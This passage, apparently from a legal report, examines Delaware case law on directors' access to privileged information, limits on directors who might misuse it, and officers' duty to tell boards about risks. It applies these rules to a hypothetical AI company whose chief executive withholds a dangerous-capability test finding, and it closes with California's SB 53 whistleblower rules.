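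On April 1, 2020, SoftBank dropped the offer, arguing that some of its conditions had not been met. Six days later the special committee sued SoftBank and the Vision Fund in WeWork's name. SoftBank then wrote to the board that Dunlevie and Frankfort had a conflict of interest because they wanted to sell their own shares in the offer. It said the board should confirm that they had no authority to sue. The two directors replied that every other director had a conflict.

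At that point SoftBank had chosen four of the board's eight directors, including the chief executive, Sandeep Mathrani. The board voted six to two, with Dunlevie and Frankfort against, to authorize management to hire a search firm to find two temporary directors. On May 29 the board appointed the firm's two candidates and made them a "New Committee", with a two-month term and pay of $250,000 each. The day before their term ended, they concluded that the special committee had no authority to bring the lawsuit. Management then asked the court for permission to drop it.

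The special committee suspected that this outcome was "preordained". To oppose the dismissal, it asked for communications among WeWork's management, its in-house lawyers and its outside law firm, Skadden, about how the New Committee was created. It did not ask for the New Committee's own legal advice. Management refused to produce any privileged communications dated on or after April 17, the day of SoftBank's letter. It also opposed questioning of Mathrani, as well as of the chief legal officer and a Skadden lawyer.

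In *In re WeWork Litigation* (2020), management first argued that SoftBank's letter had put the special committee on notice that the committee was now adverse to the company. Bouchard answered that only a board or a committee can withhold information on the ground of adversity, and WeWork's board had never decided to do so. He also doubted that the adversity was real, because the two directors were fighting SoftBank and it was "far from clear" that they were also fighting WeWork.

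Management's second argument was that because every director had a conflict, the whole board had no right to the communications. It said that executives "stuck between two factions of the Board" needed confidential advice and would be reluctant to seek it if both factions could read it later. Bouchard accepted that this was a concern but held that the board's authority outweighed it. Under section 141(a), the board has ultimate responsibility for the corporation, so management cannot claim a right to withhold the corporation's information from the board.

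Apparently to show that it was not defying anyone, management also conceded that the board could order it to disclose the communications. Bouchard thought this weakened management's argument, because if the board could demand the communications at any time, management did not have the protected space it said it needed. The concession also made little practical difference. The directors allied with SoftBank had no reason to overrule a decision that helped SoftBank, and only the two directors in the minority needed the documents.

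Bouchard held that directors are presumptively entitled to the corporation's privileged information and that management cannot limit that right on its own. WeWork had to produce the documents and make all three witnesses available. In December 2020, he refused to dismiss the special committee's lawsuit, according to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Applies Zapata To Assess New Board Committee's Motion* (2020).

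In *WeWork*, two directors wanted the information, the others did not, and the board had not voted on withholding it. The court did not treat the majority's silence as permission. Management's concession shows that the case would have been easier if a united board had demanded the documents and the chief executive had refused. The invented company is in a similar position to WeWork, since its board has never voted on who may see dangerous findings.

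Management could respond by asking for a vote. *Directors' Right to Access Privileged Communication* (2020), by lawyers at the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, recommends something close to this. It says that executives who think all the directors may have conflicts should tell the full board and let it decide what to do. They should also assume that every director will be able to read any legal advice they got beforehand.

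But a vote would turn a dispute between management and the board into one between a majority and a minority of directors, where *Kalisman* applies. To withhold privileged information from a director, the majority would still need an agreement, an openly formed committee or real adversity, which takes more than the director being outvoted.

### How much weight WeWork can bear

Bouchard described the question in *WeWork* as new, and no party had found a case that addressed it. The Court of Chancery is a trial court, so the Delaware Supreme Court could take a different view. The ruling came in a discovery dispute in a pending lawsuit and concerned legal communications. A director without such a lawsuit would normally use Section 220(d), and Laster later stressed that the two procedures have separate rules. Bouchard's holding is limited to privilege, but his reasoning about who runs a corporation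 is broader, so it bears on dangerous findings.

The same court followed the decision in 2022, in *In re Aerojet Rocketdyne Holdings, Inc*. The rocket-engine maker's eight directors had split evenly, and each half ran candidates against the other for control of the board. The half that included the chief executive tried to use the company's privilege against the other half. Vice Chancellor Will held that it could not. The two halves were adverse to each other, but neither was adverse to the company, and being on management's side did not give one half a better claim to the company's legal advice. However, the confidential work of an investigation by a committee the board had formed earlier remained protected.

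A 2021 decision, *SerVaas v. Ford Smart Mobility*, was somewhat less favorable to directors. Two executives who had served on a company's governing board sued over their dismissal and asked for privileged material about the investigations behind it. The court refused, partly because they were not seeking the material to do their jobs as directors. FairXchange later argued that the decision had changed the law for everyone. Laster disagreed and read it as a discretionary ruling on unusual facts. Another judge might give it more weight, especially against a former director with a personal claim.

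A more recent dispute raised the question of whose side the company's lawyers are on. Fritz Kundrun and Hans Mende each owned half of AMCI Group, a limited liability company, and were its only two directors. Mende was also executive chairman and ran the business day to day. When Kundrun sued for company information, Mende hired lawyers to represent the company.

In October 2025, the Court of Chancery ruled that Mende had no authority to do this alone. "Mende isn't the company. The Board is the company," the court said, according to *Chancery Addresses Issue of First Impression* (2025), an account by one of Kundrun's lawyers. The company's lawyers could stay on but had to remain neutral, and Mende could use his own lawyers to defend the case. The court was also "deeply skeptical" that a director could lose access to information just because the other director would not join the request.

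The ruling depended heavily on AMCI's operating agreement, but the court also discussed how far an officer's authority normally goes. Jones reports in *Chancery Court Rules Company Counsel Must Remain Neutral in Dispute* that the court recognized that a chief executive can often hire the company's lawyers, but did not consider a fight over one director's access to be ordinary business. A director of an AI company could use this reasoning to object if the chief executive sent the company's law firm to resist a request for test results without asking the board. The objection would be much weaker if four of the seven directors had voted to resist, because the lawyers would then have instructions from the board.

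## Refusing or limiting a director who might misuse or pass on information

Even if four of the seven directors voted to resist the request for the test results, the company would need a lawful ground for refusing it. The ground Delaware recognizes is that the requesting director has an improper purpose, which is an objection to the person. The chief executive in the example instead objects that the results are dangerous no matter who reads them.

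If the company proved that one director meant to sell the results, it could refuse that director, but the other six could still read them. An objection to the results themselves would keep out all seven, including those nobody distrusts. When Delaware judges have restricted an inspection to protect a company from misuse, they have relied on evidence about the director or the people the director would share the records with.

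### The director's intended use

Eugene Farber, a director of the Seiberling Rubber Company, demanded its stock ledger. The company refused, alleging an improper motive. Farber replied that motive was no defense and that no American court had ever denied a director access to a stock ledger.

Terry (1961), a judge of Delaware's Superior Court, reasoned in *State v. Seiberling Rubber Company* that directors may inspect records so that they can protect the corporation, and that they lose this right if they mean to use the records against it. "The test is what use the director intends to make of the record," Terry wrote, and the stock ledger was no exception. Terry treated the question of whether a director's purpose matters as new in Delaware. Courts in some other states gave directors an absolute right to records, so a company's only remedy against a very hostile director was removal from office.

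That sentence helps a director who wants a dangerous-capability finding for an honest reason, but it does not settle whether the company can withhold the finding. Farber was asking for special access to one type of record, and nobody argued that some records are too harmful for even a loyal director to see. Terry was also thinking of harm to the company, such as the misuse of a customer list, not harm to the public.

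### What counts as an improper purpose

William Henshaw had been a director of American Cement for more than eleven years, and he and his family owned about 15% of its stock. In January 1969, the company sued another director, William Caldwell, and several other people for $1.6 million over an alleged fraud. Caldwell countersued for $900,000. Henshaw thought the company's case had no merit and asked for the records behind it. He was also allied with the chairman, apparently to prepare for a fight over control of the board. The company argued that he would pass the documents to its opponents in the lawsuit.

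Duffy (1969) ordered the inspection in *Henshaw v. American Cement Corporation*. The statute then covered only stockholders, so Duffy relied on judge-made law. He held that a director may be hostile to management and still have a proper purpose, such as finding out whether the company has acted correctly. The possibility that Henshaw would misuse the records did not make his purpose improper either, and the company could sue him if he did.

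Duffy did restrict who could help with the inspection. Henshaw wanted to bring Caldwell's former assistant, who was a defendant in the fraud case, and the law firm that represented both men. Duffy barred them, reasoning that the company should not have to open its files to its opponents just because a director had chosen them as agents. But he refused to let the company withhold the records about the alleged fraud, even though it most wanted to protect those.

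A director with mixed motives may still be allowed to inspect company records. In the Mellado case, the company argued that the director wanted to regain control of the dental business he and his wife had founded. David found that the director had secondary purposes, but still recommended that the court order an inspection because his main purpose was proper.

Duffy's remedy for misuse, a later lawsuit, works fairly well when the harm is financial. It would be much less useful if a director leaked a working method for making a pathogen, because damages could not make the method secret again. An AI company could reasonably cite this difference when asking a court for strict conditions in advance, but the difference would not be evidence that the particular director planned to leak anything.

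### The proof that defeated a director

Louis Bizzari founded Suburban Waste, a trash-hauling business, and ran it with his wife, Christina. In 2013 they brought in an investor, David DiIenno, and each of the three came to own a third of the company. Bizzari went on medical leave in April 2014. He later discovered that his wife and DiIenno were in a romantic relationship, and he blamed it for the end of his marriage.

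Bizzari began spending time at his father's company, B&L Hauling, which competed directly with Suburban Waste. In January 2015 he demanded 25 categories of Suburban Waste's records, including details of its expenses, pay and bank accounts. He said he wanted to monitor the business, value his stake and investigate possible wrongdoing.

In *Bizzari v. Suburban Waste Services, Inc.* (2016), LeGrow refused Bizzari's request for records as a director. She found that the company had met its "rather substantial burden" with evidence of what he had already done. Bizzari admitted helping the hauler B&L obtain bonding, the financial guarantees it needed to bid for work. Two Suburban Waste employees testified in detail that he had tried to recruit them for B&L. He denied this, and LeGrow found his testimony false. She concluded that he wanted the records either to damage the company or to force a favorable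 settlement with his co-owners.

Bizzari never offered to sign a confidentiality agreement, which also counted against him. As a stockholder, he could still see financial statements, tax returns and a few other documents he needed to value his shares, subject to a confidentiality order.

The law firm Morris James, in *Court of Chancery Denies Director Full Inspection Rights*, called the decision "almost unprecedented", and LeGrow herself described the case as a rare exception. A company that wants to rely on this exception needs evidence, not just suspicion, about what the director has done and is likely to do next. But even without a strong case, resisting can be effective because it delays the director's access. Bizzari waited more than nineteen months for a decision, partly because the two sides first tried to negotiate.

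### Passing records to the stockholder behind the appointment

Investors often bargain for the right to choose a director, and many choose one of their own executives. Webasto, a German company, and Magna, a car-parts maker, each owned half of a joint venture that sold sunroofs in North America. Each chose three of the venture's six directors, and Magna ran it day to day. In 1998 the venture budgeted for a profit of $21 million but made $2.1 million. Franz-Josef Kortüm, Webasto's chief executive and a director of the venture, wanted to know why.

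Magna first agreed to an audit and then withdrew its consent. Webasto sued to dissolve the venture, and Kortüm demanded the venture's records. The venture, which Magna controlled, offered him access on the condition that he share nothing with Webasto, because it said Webasto wanted the information to compete.

In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Kortum v. Webasto Sunroofs Inc* (2000), Vice Chancellor Jacobs rejected that condition. Kortüm owed duties to both companies and, unless those duties conflicted, would have to tell Webasto what he learned. The venture had to prove a conflict. It showed that Webasto might someday compete with it for carmakers' business, but Jacobs found this too speculative. The venture also supplied a quarter of Webasto's profits, which gave Webasto a strong reason not to harm it.

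The one actual competitor was Hollandia, a Webasto subsidiary that sold sunroofs for cars already on the road. Kortüm had promised not to share the records with Hollandia, and Jacobs made this part of the order. Webasto could show them only to its own personnel and the people helping with the inspection. Jacobs also encouraged Kortüm to promise not to tell other outsiders. He did not require this, because the court presumes that a director will keep the company's secrets.

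An AI company could use *Kortum* to ask for a similar barrier between a director and a particular rival. The decision gives weaker support for letting an investor see everything its director sees. The sunroof venture had only two owners, and Jacobs observed that such a company often has no interest separate from theirs. A large AI developer has many stockholders, who could all suffer if one of them misused the company's secrets.

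### The duty of confidentiality and its limits

A director's duty of loyalty includes keeping the corporation's confidential information secret, whether or not the director has signed anything. No simple rule determines when sharing that information with an investor breaches the duty. In *The Rights and Duties of Blockholder Directors* (2014), Laster and Zeberkiewicz, a Delaware judge and a corporate lawyer, found that directors whom a particular investor or group has placed on a board clearly have the same right to information as their colleagues, but that it was less clear what they could do with it.

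The Court of Chancery gave a fuller answer in a dispute at Illumina, a gene-sequencing company. In May 2023, Illumina's stockholders elected Andrew Teno to the board. He had been nominated by funds controlled by the investor Carl Icahn and worked for another Icahn company. Teno gave Icahn and his affiliates confidential board information, including legal advice, and the funds used the information to sue current and former Illumina directors.

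Fioravanti (2024), in *Icahn Partners LP et al. v. Francis deSouza et al*, identified two situations in which a director may share confidential information with a stockholder:

- The stockholder put the director on the board through a contractual right or its own voting power.
- The director controls the stockholder or owes it fiduciary duties, as the manager of an investment fund does.

Neither applied to Teno. The Icahn funds owned about 1.4% of Illumina, so they could nominate him but needed other stockholders' votes to elect him. He worked for an affiliate of the funds and did not run them. He had also agreed to follow Illumina's code of conduct, which barred directors from giving confidential information to others. Fioravanti struck from the complaint the passages that used the information, but left open whether sharing might be proper in other situations.

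The rule about fund managers exists because people cannot set aside in one role what they learned in another. In the FairXchange case, Laster reasoned that Ira Weiss had "only one brain" and could not avoid sharing information with the investment funds he managed, so the funds could get the company's legal advice too. Reed Smith's *Inside the Circle of Confidentiality* describes an "implicit expectation" in Delaware law that an investor's representative can share information with the investor.

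The same reasoning probably applies to OpenAI, where most of the Foundation's directors were also to sit on the Group's board. They could hardly learn of a dangerous model as Group directors and then disregard it as Foundation directors. A similar question arises about the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and the directors they elect, though the trust's agreements may affect the answer.

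Laster and Zeberkiewicz argued that permission to share information inside an investor's organization does not extend to sharing it outside, and that an investor that receives information this way becomes subject to limits on insider trading. The company can also require the investor to sign a confidentiality agreement, according to Torys' *Information Flows Between Nominee Directors and Their Appointing Shareholders* (2018).

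Even lawful sharing of a dangerous-capability finding could be a problem. If an investor with a contractual board seat had a staff of thirty, a report meant for seven directors could reach many more people, none of them responsible for governing the company. The company can prevent this most safely when it grants the seat, by making the investor agree that certain safety information will stay with the director. A later promise from the director can also work. Jason Kalisman, the director in the Morgans Hotel case, promised not to share privileged information with the investment firm he had helped found, so the court could give him the documents without deciding whether the firm was also entitled to them.

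A code of conduct would also help, but it is unclear whether one could override the expectation of sharing that comes with a board seat granted by contract. Fioravanti did not have to decide that question because Teno had no such seat.

### A director who works for a rival or a major customer

Zync, a startup that made in-car entertainment software, gave Porsche one of its three board seats in return for a $2.9 million investment. Porsche chose an employee, Christian Knörle. In 2022, Zync was running out of money while it negotiated a contract with Mercedes, one of Porsche's competitors. According to Zync's complaint, Knörle pressed its founder for drafts of the contract, suggesting that they would help start the process for a loan from Porsche. He later asked for the final contract and other carmakers' internal data. The founder sent what Knörle wanted, but Porsche then demanded new terms,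 the loan never came, and Zync shut down.

Laster (2026), in *Zync, Inc. v. Porsche Investments Management, S.A*, allowed Zync's claims against Knörle and Porsche to proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the complaint is true, so the decision does not establish that either did anything wrong. The case also concerned damages, not a request for records. It is still a useful example of an improper purpose, because a director who requests a competitor's contract because an employer wants it is not acting as a director of the company that holds it.

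Suppose that one of the seven directors at the invented AI company is also an executive at a rival laboratory. The job alone probably would not justify withholding the test results, since Kortüm ran a company that could compete with the sunroof venture. The company might have a stronger case if the director had sent earlier board papers to the rival or was recruiting the company's researchers for it. It would also have good reason to be suspicious if the director said the purpose of a request was to judge a biological danger but asked mainly for the model's training methods.

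Without such evidence, the company could ask for a condition like the one in *Kortum*, barring the director from sharing the results with the rival. This would work reasonably well for a director who sits on the rival's finance committee, but badly for one who designs its models, because that person would take any technical lessons back to work. That director should stay out of discussions of technical details that would help the rival, and should resign if the overlap covers most of the board's important decisions.

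A director who is an executive at a customer usually has a narrower conflict. For example, a director who works for a drug company that buys access to the model could recuse from votes on the contract and its price, but would still need to know about a dangerous finding to help decide whether to release the model. If the drug company could use early news of the finding to negotiate a better deal, the director's promise not to tell its purchasing staff would address that risk.

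An investor whose employee sits on the board has its own reasons to cooperate. Dubin (2026) argues in *Calumet and VC Board Designee Risk* that recent Delaware decisions make it easier to sue an investor when its employee misuses a board seat. Dubin recommends that investors disclose conflicts, use recusal and consider whether sensitive material should stay with the board.

The other directors cannot impose recusal by leaving someone out. Laster and Zeberkiewicz trace each director's right to take part in the board's deliberations to a 1915 decision, *Lippman v. Kehoe Stenograph Co.* The court presumed that absent directors might have changed their colleagues' minds, so a board could not defend its decision by arguing that they would have lost the vote. If a board holds a special meeting without giving a director the notice that its bylaws require, any decision it makes there is void. When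 a director will not step aside, the others therefore have a reason to form a committee openly, as the CBS board did.

### A director who has leaked before

A past leak is better evidence than a general fear of leaks, but how much it proves depends on what happened. Bizzari's earlier conduct counted heavily because he was still angry and close to the competitor he had helped, and because he had lied in court about what he had done. A company would find it much harder to refuse a director who once told a reporter about a disagreement over pay, admitted it and has kept every confidence since.

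A company would have the strongest case for refusing a director who had knowingly given secret test results to an outsider, lied about it and now rejected any safeguards. The company would also need to connect the leak to the new request, for example by showing that the same outsider was asking for more. It could then argue, as Suburban Waste did, that the inspection would help the director breach a duty rather than perform one.

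Not every disclosure to an outsider is disloyal. Laster and Zeberkiewicz raised the case of a director who learns of possible crimes at the company and feels compelled to contact the police. Fioravanti cited that example and was careful not to rule out disclosing even privileged information in some circumstances. A director who warned a government agency that the company was hiding a serious danger would have a much better defense than one who sold the same information to a competitor. The scope of that defense is unsettled, especially if the company had broken no law.

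In less extreme cases, the company could ask the court to let the director read the results at the company's offices, without making copies, after signing a confidentiality agreement. Jacobs refused to limit Kortüm's copying, but only because the venture had not proved that he had a conflict. Proof of an earlier leak would give the company a stronger argument. A court could also bar particular helpers, as Duffy did, if the director wanted help from the person who had received the leak.

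If no condition would be enough, the other directors can ask the director to resign. The director may refuse, as John Schnatter did when the Papa John's board asked him. Stockholders can usually vote to remove the director instead. Only current directors have the inspection right, so once the director resigns or is removed, the company would not have to prove an improper purpose.

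## Management's duty to tell the board without being asked

Directors mostly depend on officers to speak first, because a right to inspect records does not help a director who does not know there is anything to inspect. In the invented example, the chief executive mentioned "a serious finding". If the chief executive had said nothing, none of the seven directors would have had a reason to ask. Directors could make a standing request for every test report on an unreleased model, but a court may reject a request that is too broad, and the wording might miss a new kind of test.

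Delaware law requires officers to inform the board without being asked. The duty is fairly clear in general terms, but stockholders find it hard to enforce, and an officer who kept quiet in good faith may not owe damages.

### Officers as agents of the corporation

An agent acts on behalf of someone else, called the principal, and under that person's control. Corporate officers are agents who report to the board. Delaware judges often use the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of American agency law, to decide what duties agents owe. Section 8.11 requires an agent to make a reasonable effort to tell the principal facts that the agent knows, has reason to know or should know. The duty applies if the principal would want the facts or if they are material to the agent's duties.

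This rule seems to apply directly to a chief executive who knows that an unreleased model can help with a pathogen, because directors who may have to decide on the model's release would want to know. The rule also covers what an agent should know, so an officer probably could not avoid it by arranging not to see the test results.

The rule has two qualifications. The principal can give other instructions, so a board could tell management that it does not want harmful technical details. The agent also need not disclose facts if doing so would violate "a superior duty owed by the agent to another person". An officer who learned classified information during a joint test with a government agency might be unable to share it with a director who lacked a security clearance. Management could argue that a general concern for public safety is also a duty owed to "another person", but this is much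 less clear, because the exception more naturally fits specific obligations.

In *Hampshire Group v. Kuttner* (2010), the Delaware Court of Chancery applied the Restatement's rule to corporate officers, holding that they must report material information about the work entrusted to them to a superior officer or the board. The head of testing at the hypothetical company would normally satisfy this duty by telling the chief executive. The chief executive has no superior officer, so he or she must tell the board.

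### The McDonald's decision

David Fairhurst ran human resources at McDonald's from 2015 until the company dismissed him in 2019. Stockholders alleged that he had harassed employees himself and had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment, including coordinated complaints to a federal agency and a walkout by workers in 30 cities. The duty of oversight requires a good-faith effort to have a reporting system for central risks and to respond to its warnings. Fairhurst argued that only directors have this duty.

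Laster rejected that argument in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023). Until then, no Delaware court had explicitly held that officers owe this duty. Laster reasoned that the Delaware Supreme Court had already held that officers owe the same fiduciary duties as directors, and that a board that meets six to ten times a year can monitor a company only if full-time managers give it the information. He also relied on the Restatement. He added that directors would quickly correct an officer who told them that reporting to the board was not part of the job.

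Under the decision, officers must make a good-faith effort to set up systems that bring them the information the board needs. They must also deal with "red flags", meaning warning signs that a senior officer or the board would wish to know about. These duties usually cover only the officer's own area. A chief executive's area is likely the whole company, while a head of sales would not normally have to report a biological test result. But Laster suggested that any officer might have to report a sufficiently prominent red flag, and said that no officer who receives credible evidence of lawbreaking can ignore it because it falls outside their area.

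Laster wrote in the opinion that officers have a duty to "address or report upward" what they see, so a chief executive who had postponed the model's release and tightened security might argue that these steps addressed the danger and that telling the board was unnecessary. But elsewhere he described an officer's job as including both reporting red flags and addressing them.

An older case about the airline Tower Air leaves some room for the same argument. The bankruptcy trustee who sued alleged that the airline's officers did nothing when its safety director told them about maintenance problems. In 2005 a federal appeals court held that only bad faith could explain such passivity. The court was "less sure" about the separate allegation that the officers had failed to tell the directors, and did not decide it.

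A chief executive who works hard to contain a dangerous model is in a better position than the officers at Tower Air. But having dealt with the problem is a weak reason for not telling the board if the board still has decisions to make. Laster cited an earlier ruling that officers must disclose facts they should know may affect their principals' decisions. A finding about pathogens could affect whether the board decides to release the model, insure the company or replace the chief executive.

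On March 1, 2023, Laster dismissed the stockholders' claims against McDonald's directors in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Opinion Dismissing Claims Against Director Defendants* (2023). Morris James' *Chancery Dismisses Oversight Claim Based on Board's Response to Red Flags* explains that he did so because the board had responded to the warnings it received. The same day, the court's *Order Granting Dismissal Under Rule 23.1* (2023) ended the claim against Fairhurst too, because that claim belonged to McDonald's and the stockholders had neither asked the board to bring it nor shown that asking would be futile. The ruling that officers owe a duty of oversight comes from a trial court, in a case where the officer, Fairhurst, was not held liable.

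### The board's duty to have a reporting system

Directors have to do their part by making sure that bad news can reach them. This rule comes from *Caremark* (1996), a case about a health-care company that had paid about $250 million over allegations of illegal payments to doctors. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted it in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors act in bad faith, and so breach their duty of loyalty, in either of two situations:

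- They completely fail to set up any system for reporting or control.
- They have a system but consciously fail to monitor it, for example by ignoring the red flags it produces.

Plaintiffs rarely win oversight claims. The judge in *Caremark* called the theory "possibly the most difficult" in corporation law on which to win a judgment. Plaintiffs must show more than bad results or a mediocre reporting system. Courts have dismissed claims against the directors of General Motors, whose defective cars had killed people, and of a bank that paid $50 million for breaking anti-money-laundering rules.

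Blue Bell, a Texas ice cream maker, was an exception. Inspectors found repeated problems at its factories from 2009 onward. The company had five positive tests for listeria, a potentially deadly bacterium, in 2013 and ten more in 2014. Its managers knew this, but the minutes of the board's 2014 meetings contain no report of it. In September 2014, the directors heard that an outside sanitation audit had gone well. They met in February 2015, four days before the company's first recall, and did not discuss listeria. Three people died, and the company had to recall all its products and lay off more than a third of its workers.

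In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously allowed a Blue Bell stockholder's suit to go ahead. Blue Bell's board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety, and no rule that managers must report on it. The directors replied that the company had safety manuals and government inspections, and that managers regularly briefed them on operations. Chief Justice Strine answered that managers probably discuss some operational issue at every board meeting of every company. Directors must try to set up a board-level system to monitor the company's central compliance risks, and he called food safety "mission critical" for a business that made only ice cream.

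Like the managers of the invented company, Blue Bell's managers had alarming test results and chose what the directors would hear. But the suit against Blue Bell's directors survived because the board had apparently made no effort to require reports, and the managers' silence was part of the evidence for that. The court had to assume that the complaint was true, so it decided only that the stockholder could continue the suit.

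Directors will usually not be liable if the board has a reasonable reporting system and managers get around it. The Delaware Supreme Court cited *Desimone v. Barrows* (2007), in which a judge dismissed a claim against directors because management had intentionally kept the information from their audit committee. Directors can also rely in good faith on what officers report. A chief executive who deletes the pathogen result from a regular safety report may therefore protect the directors from liability while increasing his or her own.

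### Boeing

Two Boeing 737 MAX airplanes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing everyone on board. In both cases, software that relied on a single faulty sensor pushed the plane's nose down. Stockholders sued Boeing's directors and officers, using more than 44,100 documents they had obtained by inspecting the company's records.

The Delaware Court of Chancery let both kinds of oversight claim against the directors proceed in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021). None of Boeing's five board committees was responsible for overseeing airplane safety, though several airlines' boards had safety committees. A former director had observed that Boeing's board had no tools for overseeing safety. Even after the first crash, the chief compliance officer's report for the board's December 2018 meeting did not cover product safety.

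Vice Chancellor Zurn also thought it reasonable to infer that events in the directors' favor had not happened if the documents did not show them. If an AI company leaves dangerous findings out of its minutes to keep them secret, a judge may later conclude that nobody told the board. A short entry recording when directors received a briefing on a biological risk would help prevent that without describing the pathogen.

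The case against the directors settled for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra's *Boeing's Board Agrees to $237.5 Million*. Zurn had dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers much earlier because the stockholders had not shown that the board was incapable of pursuing those claims for the company.

### Whether dangerous capabilities are a central risk

Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues (2021) placed *Boeing* in a series of cases about "core risks" that followed serious product-safety failures. Dangerous capabilities probably count as such a risk for a company like Anthropic or OpenAI, because AI models are its main product and a single disaster could expose it to lawsuits, new regulation and the loss of its customers. These companies also test for such capabilities because they regard them as a serious hazard, so they would find it awkward to argue in court that the subject was peripheral.

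The argument is weaker because oversight cases are mostly about breaking the law, and judges are reluctant to hold directors liable for business risks that turn out badly. For example, a judge dismissed an oversight claim over Citigroup's loss of billions of dollars on subprime mortgages. Having a model that can help make a weapon is not in itself illegal. But laws that require AI developers to assess and report catastrophic risks, such as California's SB 53, make it easier to describe the danger as a matter of legal compliance.

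Directors at Alphabet and Meta, which make most of their money from advertising, could argue that AI is one business among several. Blue Bell's case was unusually simple because the company had a single product. But Boeing also had several lines of business, and it is hard to dismiss a risk of mass casualties as minor just because another division is more profitable.

The *Caremark* decision left the level of detail appropriate for oversight to directors' business judgment. A board could reasonably choose to be told of each dangerous finding and its severity, with a summary of the evidence but not the harmful details. However, it cannot safely let management decide whether to raise the subject at all.

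The directors in the example are also at risk themselves, because they have heard that there is "a serious finding". If they never ask what it is, a stockholder could claim that they ignored a red flag. That claim would be difficult, since a plaintiff usually has to show that directors knew of evidence of misconduct, and such a vague remark proves little. Still, asking what the finding is would protect them much better than relying on that defense.

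### The balancing duty of public benefit corporations

In a public benefit corporation, the balancing duty in section 365 of the Delaware General Corporation Law gives the board another reason to want the information. People whom a pathogen could kill are surely among those whose interests the directors must weigh, and the directors cannot do that if they know nothing about the pathogen.

The statute places this duty on the board, so a chief executive who withholds a finding because silence seems best for humanity may have weighed the right interests but should not weigh them alone. The company must also report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of those affected. Directors would struggle to prepare an honest report on safety without knowing about the main dangers.

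However, section 365 gives stockholders little power to collect damages. Stockholders need a minimum shareholding to sue, and the section protects directors who have no conflict of interest. Unless the charter provides otherwise, these directors' failure to strike the right balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty under the rules on exculpation, which let a company's charter shield its directors from damages for carelessness. This protection applies only to the balancing duty and does not cover a board that makes no effort to oversee a central risk. A stockholder with a strong case about oversight would therefore do better to rely on *Caremark* and use section 365 as evidence that safety was part of the board's job.

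### Executives who deceived their boards

Courts have dealt severely with executives who withheld information from their boards for their own benefit. In 1988 the British publisher Robert Maxwell and the buyout firm KKR were both bidding for Macmillan, an American publisher. Macmillan's chief executive, Edward Evans, and its president, William Reilly, favored KKR, whose offer would give management a stake in the company. Evans secretly told KKR what Maxwell had bid. At the board meeting that followed, both men did not mention the tip while the directors heard that the auction had been fair. The board approved KKR's offer.

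In *Mills Acquisition Co. v. Macmillan* (1989), the Delaware Supreme Court called this silence "a fraud upon the board". The court blocked an agreement that would have let KKR buy some of Macmillan's businesses. It held that a board's decision loses its usual protection when people who stood to gain from the decision deceived the board. It also criticized the directors for supervising the auction too loosely.

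In *Hollinger International v. Black* (2004), Conrad Black was chairman of a newspaper company and controlled it through a holding company. He had promised to support the board's search for a buyer or other deal. When David and Frederick Barclay became interested in one of the company's newspapers, the Daily Telegraph, he secretly negotiated to sell them the holding company instead and misled the board about his dealings with them. The Court of Chancery found that Black had breached his fiduciary duties, and it blocked the sale.

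These two cases establish that silence can be a breach and that a judge can stop a transaction because of it. An AI company's board might cite them if management hid a dangerous finding to complete a share sale or collect bonuses tied to a model's release. They would be less useful against a chief executive who gained nothing and honestly feared a leak. Motives are often mixed, however, because a finding that is dangerous to publish may also be expensive to act on. A judge would want to know whether management had been equally secretive about results that did not threaten a release date.

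### Liability, and when silence might be in good faith

An officer can breach the duty to inform without having to pay damages. Under *Hampshire*, an officer is liable for failing to share information only if the failure was grossly negligent or disloyal. Gross negligence in Delaware means something close to recklessness. In *McDonald's*, the Delaware Court of Chancery required bad faith for a breach of the duty of oversight. The officer must have consciously failed to try to set up an information system, or consciously ignored red flags.

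Since August 2022, Delaware has also let a company's charter protect senior officers from damages for carelessness when stockholders sue on their own behalf. The protection does not cover claims that belong to the corporation, as most claims over a hidden finding would. The corporation would also have to show that the silence harmed it. If management concealed a dangerous ability but fixed it before release, there might be no loss to recover.

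The directors are usually best placed to act. They can discipline or fire the chief executive, or have the company sue. Stockholders can sue on the company's behalf only if the board wrongly refuses to or cannot judge the matter impartially. A bankruptcy trustee does not face that obstacle, which helps explain why several early cases about officers came from bankruptcies. Dismissal is not always much of a penalty. When Boeing's board removed its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, it called his departure a retirement and let him keep unvested stock awards worth about $38.6 million, according to the stockholders' complaint.

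Whether silence was in good faith would depend heavily on how long it lasted and how much management withheld. A chief executive who waits a week while testers repeat a surprising result has a good defense, because the duty is to make a reasonable effort and a false alarm could mislead the board. A chief executive who reports the finding's severity and the evidence for it but withholds a genetic sequence also has a good defense, especially if the board has approved that practice.

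Saying nothing for months while the board voted to release the model would be much harder to defend. The chief executive could point to a sincere fear of leaks, written advice from security experts, and real efforts to reduce the danger. Those facts might defeat a claim of bad faith, which requires more than poor judgment. But they would not give the chief executive authority to decide what the board may know. Under the reasoning in *WeWork*, that authority belongs to the board, which could still demand the information and dismiss the chief executive.

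If management thinks some directors cannot keep a secret, the most defensible course is to tell the board that a serious finding exists, describe its severity as far as is safe, and ask how the board wants to receive the rest. Officers below the chief executive usually meet their own duty by reporting to a superior, but a head of safety who learns that the chief executive has told the board nothing may have to go further if the danger is great enough or the company is breaking the law. Federal sentencing guidelines, which Laster cited in *McDonald's*, recommend that the person who runs a company's compliance program have direct access to the board or a board committee. An AI company could give its head of safety the same access.

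### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 created another way for information to reach directors, one that does not depend on the chief executive. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on September 29, 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Most of its duties fall on a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

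Such a company must have an internal process for anonymous reports from employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can use it if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53's transparency rules. The company must give the employee who made the report monthly updates on the investigation. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) adds that the company must share summaries of the reports and its responses with officers and directors every quarter.

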